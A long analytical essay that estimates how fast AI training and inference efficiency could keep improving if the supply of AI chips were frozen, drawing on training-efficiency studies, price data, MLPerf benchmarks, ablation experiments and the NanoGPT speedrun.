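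During a hardware-only pause, real gains from data matter about as much as those from better algorithms, because human experts can write better training material without new chips. But if that material mainly teaches models to do well on popular benchmarks, the estimates will overstate how fast the compute needed for general capability is falling. Epoch AI's review corrects for this only slightly, because models transfer some of what they learn to other tasks.

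### Developers choose how much computation to use

Whitfill (2025) raises a more damaging problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some have better methods, and developers decide how much computation and data to use after seeing how their methods perform in small experiments. The statistical analysis does not measure the quality of the methods directly, so its estimates mix the effect of quality with the effect of scale.

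The error can make the estimate of efficiency growth too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of methods to data, and the estimate is too low. If good methods let a developer outperform others with less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data, and the estimate is too high.

There is some evidence for the second case. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, other researchers estimate that β, the exponent for training text, is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Since the calculation divides by this exponent, a value nine times too low would make the growth rate nine times too high. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and efficiency would grow by about 12% a year. That would not offset the loss of 20% of chips a year in the earlier example.

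Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The original study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of developers' methods and the amount of data they used was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ, so they illustrate the problem but do not correct for it.

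Anson Ho accepts the criticism of his own paper and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks algorithmic progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches all support that estimate. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, since they mostly share the same weakness. Whitfill thinks this weakness affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from past models.

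Direct comparisons make 12% a year look too low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 from 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. For a smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, the computing cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project, matches it for $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates, the remaining factor of 100 is growth of about 1.9 times a year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

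### What counts as algorithmic progress

The same essay argues that people use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different things, which should not be combined into one exponential curve. Its author says they have no experience training language models, but the distinctions are useful for thinking about a hardware pause.

The essay estimates that improvements to the core learning method, such as the network's design, have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of only about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Tuning software to particular chips can also save a lot of compute, but only until utilisation reaches its ceiling. Better data is a third source of gains. Reasoning and the ability to handle images are harder to express as savings because they let models do new things.

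According to the essay, there may also be double counting in a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year in 2025. For example, a company using 60% of its chips' rated speed might buy more chips and see utilisation drop to 40% because the bigger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, the company sees a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while an outsider sees more chips at the same utilisation. Multiplying the growth in chips by that 1.5 counts the same gain twice. If the number of chips stopped growing, much of this repair work would no longer be necessary, and it could not be a source of yearly efficiency growth.

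The eight-month halving may also include gains that came from bigger training runs rather than new inventions. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times more computation in a run of 2025 size than in one of 2018 size. The 2024 method would then record a tenfold gain in efficiency between those years even if nobody invented anything, because developers were using the same invention in bigger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, supports this with laboratory tests and a survey of other work, which together account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain at small scale.

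Ho finds the argument fairly persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and growing scale help explain the gap, though he is not sure they account for all of it. Any part of the measured rate that depends on growing scale would disappear once training runs stopped getting bigger.

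### Applying past rates to a freeze

Past rates of efficiency improvement are a better guide to how quickly developers could match existing models during a pause than to how quickly they could surpass them, because followers could still learn from those models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3x to 60x per year for catch-up progress. It warns that governments would have to keep lowering any legal limit on the size of training runs, and that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors.

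The width of that range makes a large difference to how soon a small cluster could train a given model. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it needs 23 times as much compute as 1,000 H100s can supply in 100 days, which is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Efficiency gains would close that gap in 2.9 years at a factor of 3 a year, in 1.4 years at a factor of 10 and in about nine months at a factor of 60. Even 2.9 years is short for an international agreement. At Whitfill's 12% a year, closing the gap would take almost three decades.

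The most relevant number for the best models is how much capability rises each year at equal computation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate at about 0.3 units on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a little over half of the progress at the frontier would continue if training runs stopped growing.

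Mertens and colleagues attribute much less of the improvement to efficiency. In their analysis, computation accounts for 80 to 90% of what the best models can do. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of 2023 in their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from early 2025, and find that the increase in computation was enough to explain the whole improvement.

This comparison probably exaggerates the role of computation. It implies that the largest training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold in less than two years, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts their growth at about fivefold a year. The comparison starts too low because it begins with Llama 2, an open model well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. The computation figures for large closed models are also guesses by outsiders. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which produced much of the recent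 progress. When Mertens and colleagues add the few reasoning models in their data, they find that frontier progress depends somewhat less on scale, though scale remains the biggest factor.

Recent experience somewhat supports the higher share. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, and OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI did this by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, while the number of chips available for experiments and inference kept increasing.

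None of these rates can simply be carried over to a freeze, because the release date in the formulas stands for everything that changed from one year to the next. Methods improved, but developers also hired more researchers, bought more data, trained larger models to learn from and had many more chips for testing ideas. The estimates cover no period in which the world's supply of AI chips stopped growing, so they cannot show how much of the yearly gain came from the extra chips and how much from ideas that would have arrived anyway.

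## Getting more inference from the same chips

Training statistics leave out inference, which took up roughly half of OpenAI's computation in 2025. A laboratory that learns to produce each answer with less computation can serve more users with the same chips, run more AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps), let its model reason for longer, or move the spare chips to research and training. If OpenAI needed only a third as much computation per answer, it could serve the same users with a sixth of its chips instead of half. Moving the freed chips to research and training would increase the computation for that work by two thirds. Such a move could at most double that computation, even if inference needed no chips at all, but the other three uses have no such limit.

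### How a chip produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process all the tokens of a question at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. But it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each one. This usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. The chip also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step.

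Batching means handling many conversations together, so that the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. Red Hat, a software company, got 40% more work out of a speech-recognition model by tuning the batch size. Better scheduling added 12.8%, and a faster way of launching operations on the chip added 6%.

Lower precision means storing each number with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it doesn't fit on an H100, which has 80 GB. The table compares two settings that do fit, assuming that the chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second and that each conversation needs 1 GB of cache at 16 bits, enough for about 3,000 tokens.

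| | 8-bit parameters, 16-bit cache | 4-bit parameters, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Memory left for caches | 10 GB | 45 GB |
| Conversations at once | 10 | 90 |
| Memory read for each round of tokens | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Rounds per second | 42 | 42 |
| Total tokens per second | 420 | 3,800 |

Halving the precision gives nine times the output here because the model barely fitted in memory before. On a GB300, a newer chip with 288 GB of memory according to NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, the same change would multiply the number of conversations by only 2.3, from 218 to 506.

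In 2025, NVIDIA reduced most of the parameters of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to four bits each and still met a benchmark's accuracy target of 99% of the original score. Going from four bits to one, the extreme case, would shrink the parameters only fourfold more, and one bit can represent only two values, compared with 16 for four bits. NVIDIA reports that four-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of eight-bit arithmetic on its Blackwell chips. The H100, from the previous generation, has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so using four-bit parameters on it only saves memory.

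Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model, or an added part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. NVIDIA uses up to three guesses for DeepSeek-R1. With three guesses, if each has a 70% chance of being right when the ones before it were, a pass yields about 2.5 tokens on average instead of one.

But these savings don't simply multiply. In the H100 example, 10 conversations use about 3% of the chip's rated arithmetic speed and 90 use about 27%. Checking three guesses for each of the 90 would take more than 100%, so a service that already fills its chips with conversations gains little from guessing ahead.

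Better code for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, reduces memory access and wasted time between operations. Operators can also process questions and generate answers on separate chips, tuning each set for its task. NVIDIA credits this separation for much of a nearly 1.5-fold gain on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though the comparison also switched to a system with more closely connected chips.

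Other techniques change the model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic by more than 90%. All 235 billion must still stay in memory, though, and even at four bits each they would not fit on a single H100. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which reduces both memory and arithmetic. A distilled model with a tenth of the original's parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run per token, but the saving is useful only if the smaller model is good enough for the job.

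### What prices show

Companies rarely publish how much computation an answer takes, so researchers look at prices instead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample covers 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers also used AIME-style competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

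The paper's main analysis keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, which the paper summarises as 5 to 10 times. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate is 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices may not have fallen. Prices fell much faster for better models, with the top group on GPQA-Diamond getting 31 times cheaper a year and the bottom group 1.7 times.

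To isolate efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues restrict the data to open models and then divide by the improvement in hardware prices:

| Yearly fall in price for a given score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models, unbeaten only | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models, unbeaten only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, after dividing out hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open models, after dividing out hardware | 0.85× | 1.9× |

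The bottom row is the biggest problem for the threefold figure because, without the filter, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score rose slightly once the effect of hardware was removed. The filter creates part of the decline, as the focus on record holders does in some of the training estimates. The paper defends the filter on the grounds that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. That is reasonable, and anyone trying to get the most from a frozen chip stock would also pick the cheapest models. But the threefold rate then applies to the most efficient models, and the average open model improved much more slowly.

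The restriction to open models is meant to remove profit margins. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Readers of an earlier version of *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) objected that providers may set prices for fast replies, or charge extra to signal quality. But a markup would affect the trend only if it changed over time. I'm more wary of how much the restriction's effect varies, since it removes a factor of 1.2 on one test and 2.5 on the other. It would also remove real progress if closed laboratories had found savings that open developers lacked.

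The hardware step holds up better, at least on its own terms. The paper assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so it divides by 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis it relies on found that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, so the divisor should be 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 3.6. A newer Epoch AI comparison finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as a chip from 2016, a gain of roughly 1.5 times a year. Dividing by that leaves 3.1.

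These figures all rest on launch prices and rated arithmetic speed, but inference depends on more than that. In NVIDIA's tests with DeepSeek-R1, the GB300 produced about five times as many tokens per chip as the H200, which is from the H100's generation (the H200 result is unverified). If the GB300 cost twice as much, switching to it would cut the cost per token 2.5-fold. If providers switched to newer chips during the study, part of the threefold gain came from hardware, and a freeze would end that part.

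The paper also cites a study of energy efficiency that found a similar gain of 3.1 times with hardware held constant, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it works out to only about 1.8 times a year.

Prices would become a poor guide to efficiency once a freeze began, because answers could get more expensive even as the computation behind each one kept falling. Providers pay rent for chips, and rents rise when chips are scarce. The hourly rent of an H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in September 2026 because companies could not get enough newer chips, according to a South Korean report, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Measures of the current rent also differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53, well above the transaction rate in its title.

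### The same chip with newer software

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark with two rounds a year, avoids the problem of prices. Companies run a fixed model on their chips and must stay close to its original accuracy. In the offline test, a system works through a pile of requests in any order. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to respond quickly. Comparing rounds for the same chip shows what software alone achieved:

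| Model and chip | Test | September 2025 to April 2026 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | Offline | 1.68× | 1.08× |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 | Server | 2.77× | 1.30× |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB200 | Offline | 1.68× | 1.08× |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300 | Offline | 1.21× | No result |
| Llama 3.1 405B on GB300 | Server | 1.52× | No result |

The GB200's April result comes from the Chinese edition of NVIDIA's performance page. In its summary of the September round, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a best-case software gain of 1.6 times. The table's 1.30 compares two 288-chip systems, and the September system still produced fewer tokens per chip than April's best system, which was smaller.

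Gains were large while engineers were getting used to a new model and then shrank. Eight B200 chips ran Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, only 4% faster in September 2026 than in April 2025. Different companies submitted the two results, and few engineers still have a reason to tune such an old model, so 4% may understate what is possible. While the model was still a priority, the H100's server score on it rose 44% between two benchmark rounds in 2024 and 2025, according to xpu.pub.

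New models restart the process, which is one reason overall efficiency keeps rising. But much of the early gain on each new model comes from engineers recovering speed lost to its unfamiliar design, so multiplying these gains across models would exaggerate long-term progress. The Decoder adds that the tests use standardised conditions and don't show how a service performs under real traffic.

New chips still matter more than improvements on existing ones. In preview results from September 2026, NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, was 1.75 to 3.7 times as fast per chip as the GB300. A fabrication pause would rule out that kind of gain.

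### Cheaper answers and better answers

Most of these techniques reduce the compute needed for an existing capability. Lower precision, batching and better code do not make a model more capable, and a distilled model is usually less capable than its teacher. These techniques can raise the best available capability only if developers use the saved compute for something else, such as longer reasoning, which Knaan Harpaz named as a way a chip halt could fail.

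Developers already rely heavily on longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Among the unbeaten models, holding the price constant removes about half of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond and 15 to 20% on the other two tests. The researchers suggest that mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and doesn't directly make answers more expensive.

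Raising scores by spending more on each answer gets expensive quickly. On GPQA-Diamond, a tenfold higher price goes with an improvement equivalent to moving from 50% to about 64%. At a constant price, the same improvement took about ten months of general progress. A laboratory could therefore gain most of a year by spending ten times as much on each answer, but a second such gain would require spending a hundred times the original amount. With a fixed chip stock, it would have to answer far fewer questions. That might be acceptable for a few valuable research problems, but it would not work for a product with millions of users.

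These figures are correlations and don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because expensive models are often larger too. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA-Diamond, price adds no explanatory power beyond release date, though seven models are too few to be conclusive. The constant-price trend also comes from years when training runs were still growing, so we can't use it to predict how much reasoning would improve a model whose training had stopped.

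Training also uses inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of problems, and generating those attempts is inference. More efficient inference therefore reduces the compute needed for this part of training, which gives developers a way to improve their best models on the same chips.

### Longer tasks

The same chips complete fewer tasks when each task takes more tokens, which offsets efficiency gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an NVIDIA blog post (Koparkar, 2026), cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If efficiency triples each year, in about two and a half years an agent will use as much compute as a simple chat request does today.

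Caching helps because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and providers charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens. But the cache takes up memory. In the H100 example, a conversation 15 times as long would need 7.5 GB of cache at the lower precision, so the chip could handle 6 conversations at once instead of 90. Its total output would fall from 3,800 tokens a second to about 250. Better methods can shrink the cache further, but under a freeze operators could not buy chips with more memory.

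## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Unlike statistics on released models, controlled experiments can separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. In an ablation, researchers take a modern training recipe, replace one innovation with its predecessor, and measure how much more computation the recipe then needs to reach the same result. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5.

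Most estimates treat that gain as a single number, but it can depend on the size of the run. It is safer to write it as a function of computation, f(C):

performance of the old method with C = performance of the new method with C ÷ f(C)

If f(C) is 2 at every compute scale C, the innovation halves the compute needed for both a student's training run and OpenAI's. If f(C) rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent. Larger runs then gain more from the same innovation, so scaling up alone can look like algorithmic progress.

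### Single innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models. They ran ablations on a Transformer with just 3.6 million parameters and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same next-token prediction error.

| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain |
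|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) predicts a combined gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern recipe depend on one another, so removing one part loses more efficiency than adding it originally gained.

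During a freeze, researchers would keep publishing small improvements of this kind. If ten papers each offered a 20% gain, the gains would multiply to sixfold, but a developer who combined all ten should expect less.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and up to 20.5 million for the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results:

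prediction error = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

The 1.9 is the lowest error any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as computation grows. The LSTM had α = 0.067 and A = 39.7, and the Transformer had α = 0.093 and A = 86.2.

The small difference between the two exponents has a large effect. To halve the error above the floor, an LSTM needs 2^(1 ÷ 0.067), or about 31,000, times as much computation, while a Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18.

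| Error above the floor | LSTM needs | Transformer needs | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7× |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 25× |
| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 210× |

The table uses the rounded values above, so its first two rows differ slightly from the 7.9 and 29 that Gundlach and colleagues report. The last row extrapolates well beyond their experiments. When they reversed the four post-2017 changes, the exponent stayed almost the same (0.089 against 0.093), so those changes help about equally at every size they tested.

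The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide computation between model size and training text. Advice from 2020 favoured bigger models, but a 2022 study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the newer advice saves almost no computation in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. In a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they use for 2023, it cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

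At that 2023 size, they estimate that the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the correction 3.7 and everything else they counted 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the correction, account for 88% of the total.

The estimate of 352 is the least certain figure here. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the estimate extends the curves across a 65,000-fold increase in computation. Widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Earlier studies of other designs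 mostly found similar exponents, although one on speech also found a steeper curve for the Transformer. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain is more robust than the total, since it held for every exponent gap they tried.

The choice of baseline can make the same models appear to improve quickly or not at all. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold, which means no improvement over time. Nobody building a leading model today would use an LSTM, so the 63% is a poor guide to how fast developers can improve on their current methods.

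### Gains without greater scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if computing power stopped growing. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain from each modification by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took by the number the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final error.

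| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention does the same arithmetic with less memory traffic, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

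Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue under a freeze because the first three methods help even tiny models. But the methods' combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. They tested only two sizes and stopped training well before it was complete, so it's hard to tell whether the methods lose value in larger models. The 3.5 figure certainly shouldn't be applied to a frontier model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports the 3.5 gain for a model of 165 million parameters, but he was describing an earlier version of the study, which he co-wrote.

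The last two rows of the results are also inconsistent. On the larger model, both methods had a lower final error than the unmodified version, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's own definition. If the reported errors are correct, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to helpful as the model grew. That would be stronger evidence of scale dependence than Sanderson and colleagues claim.

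Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer, based on the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The base version beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 23 times less computation, and a larger version roughly matched the best earlier English-to-French system with 52 times less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of computation, so the two groups roughly agree on the biggest innovation. They disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which Sanderson and colleagues credit with a 7- to 11-fold gain and Gundlach and colleagues with at most a twofold gain. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

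Layer normalisation dates from 2016, and developers have widely adopted both it and rotary encoding. The experiments show that such improvements existed, but further improvements would weaken the effect of a hardware freeze on AI progress only if many remain to be found.

### A race on eight chips

Contests with fixed hardware come closer to testing that. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small language model on eight H100s until its error in predicting web text falls to 3.28. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's page, entrants may change almost anything except the training and test text and some slow compiler settings, and they must repeat the run enough times to rule out luck.

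The starting code took 45 minutes in May 2024. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds on 28 October, which is about 400 times faster than the starting code.

| Change | Date | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.4× |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.3× |
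| Four changes to the network's design | October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.5× |
| FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.4× |
| Lower precision in the output layer, other tuning | January 2025 | 204 s | 188.5 s | 1.1× |
| N-gram hints | October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0× |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by the source of their ideas. Together, these records made training 31 times faster by March 2026. Ideas taken straight from outside research contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. Much of the early speedup therefore came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew. The record then stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and most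 improvements later that year saved less than 3% each.

The contest's two-year record therefore gives an inflated annual rate. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out and gets about 1.6-fold a year. His own experiments imply almost the same rate for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same calculation gives 1.8-fold a year with the 39.9-second record and 2.4-fold with the 6.7-second record. A single idea caused that increase in the long-run rate, after dozens of people had already spent two years optimising the code.

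Brunborg's method retrieves hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This presumably saves the network from learning common phrases itself. A large model has already learned those phrases, so the method would probably help it much less. But it may still be useful at scale. METR notes that an earlier speedrun record, which gave the network extra information about pairs of tokens, drew on work by DeepSeek.

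Some of the contest's methods work in large models. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted one of them, Muon. The organisers also scaled up their October 2024 recipe from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion and matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The speedup on the small model at the time was at least 3.4-fold. The two figures measure different things, but Gundlach also finds slightly larger gains at the small size. The organisers concede that some of their methods probably won't scale.

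Nanochat, a related contest, tries to screen out tricks that work at only one model size. Its rules, as Mintlify presents them, require every improvement to work across models of different depths. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, who runs nanochat, says many of its recent improvements came from the speedrun.

The speedrun leaves out gains from data because everyone must use the same text. Gundlach estimates that better text and better use of it would add roughly another factor of ten since GPT-2, raising the annual efficiency gain to about 2.2 times. He attributes much of this extra gain to how developers use text, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same material many times.

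In July, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, with no clear sign that the work was getting harder. At that rate, Brunborg's sixfold speedup would have taken nearly 3,000 hours. METR also had AI agents try to improve on the 85.56-second record from March. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with what people had achieved, and the gains older models reported were only noise. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 agent runs on a related speedrun, and its researchers are not convinced that the methods found this way would help in real training.

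### What a freeze would keep

A freeze caps the largest training runs but doesn't shrink them. Developers would keep the Transformer's full advantage at today's scale and could still gain from a new scale-dependent method if it worked at that scale.

Suppose a new method's advantage grows with computation as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. If it first matches current methods at 10²⁴ FLOP, a 10²⁶ FLOP run using it would perform as well as a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using current methods, and a laboratory could use it during the freeze. If it first matches them at 10²⁸ FLOP, it would need about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP run using current methods, so nobody would adopt it. A laboratory could make some methods of this second kind useful by giving one run a larger share of the existing chips, but the capacity of those chips would still limit the size of the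 run.

If the largest runs had stopped growing in 2017, just after the Transformer appeared, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that the 2022 correction would have added almost nothing at that size. The other changes would have raised efficiency about 2.6-fold by 2023, or 17% a year. Including their rough upper estimates for better data and better tokenization raises the rate to about 54% a year.

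If developers had been able to train at 2023's scale in 2012 but had never gone beyond it, the Transformer would have had its full advantage as soon as it arrived, and efficiency would have grown 3,360-fold in 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. A freeze now would also start from a large scale, but efficiency would grow that fast again only if researchers found another invention as important as the Transformer, which supplied 72% of the total gain on the logarithmic measure.

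Small experiments could lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate efficiency gains at larger scale. The 2022 correction would have seemed useless at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while layer normalisation and rotary encoding looked better on Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model than on their larger one. A frozen chip stock would still allow tests at today's scale, though they are expensive. The experiments described here measure only next-token prediction, so they leave out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

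Developers with small clusters may catch up more slowly than the statistics on released models imply, because they get less from scale-dependent methods. In the earlier example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply only 1/23 of the computation needed to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 100 days. If rates from such tiny models hold for much larger ones, efficiency growth of 1.6 times a year would close that gap in 6.7 years, and growth of 2.4 times a year would close it in 3.6. These developers could also train on the outputs of existing models, which none of these experiments allowed, so the wait would probably be shorter.

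## Research records and laboratories short of chips

How fast efficiency could rise during a freeze depends partly on how much computation researchers need to find new methods. Research papers record how much computation past innovations took to develop. Chinese laboratories offer a more direct test, because American export controls have kept them short of chips for years.

### What past innovations took to develop

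In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He chose methods the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them.

For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The models in the 2017 Transformer paper, for example, took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

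| Innovation | Year | Experiment compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures across chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Correction to the balance of model size and text | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

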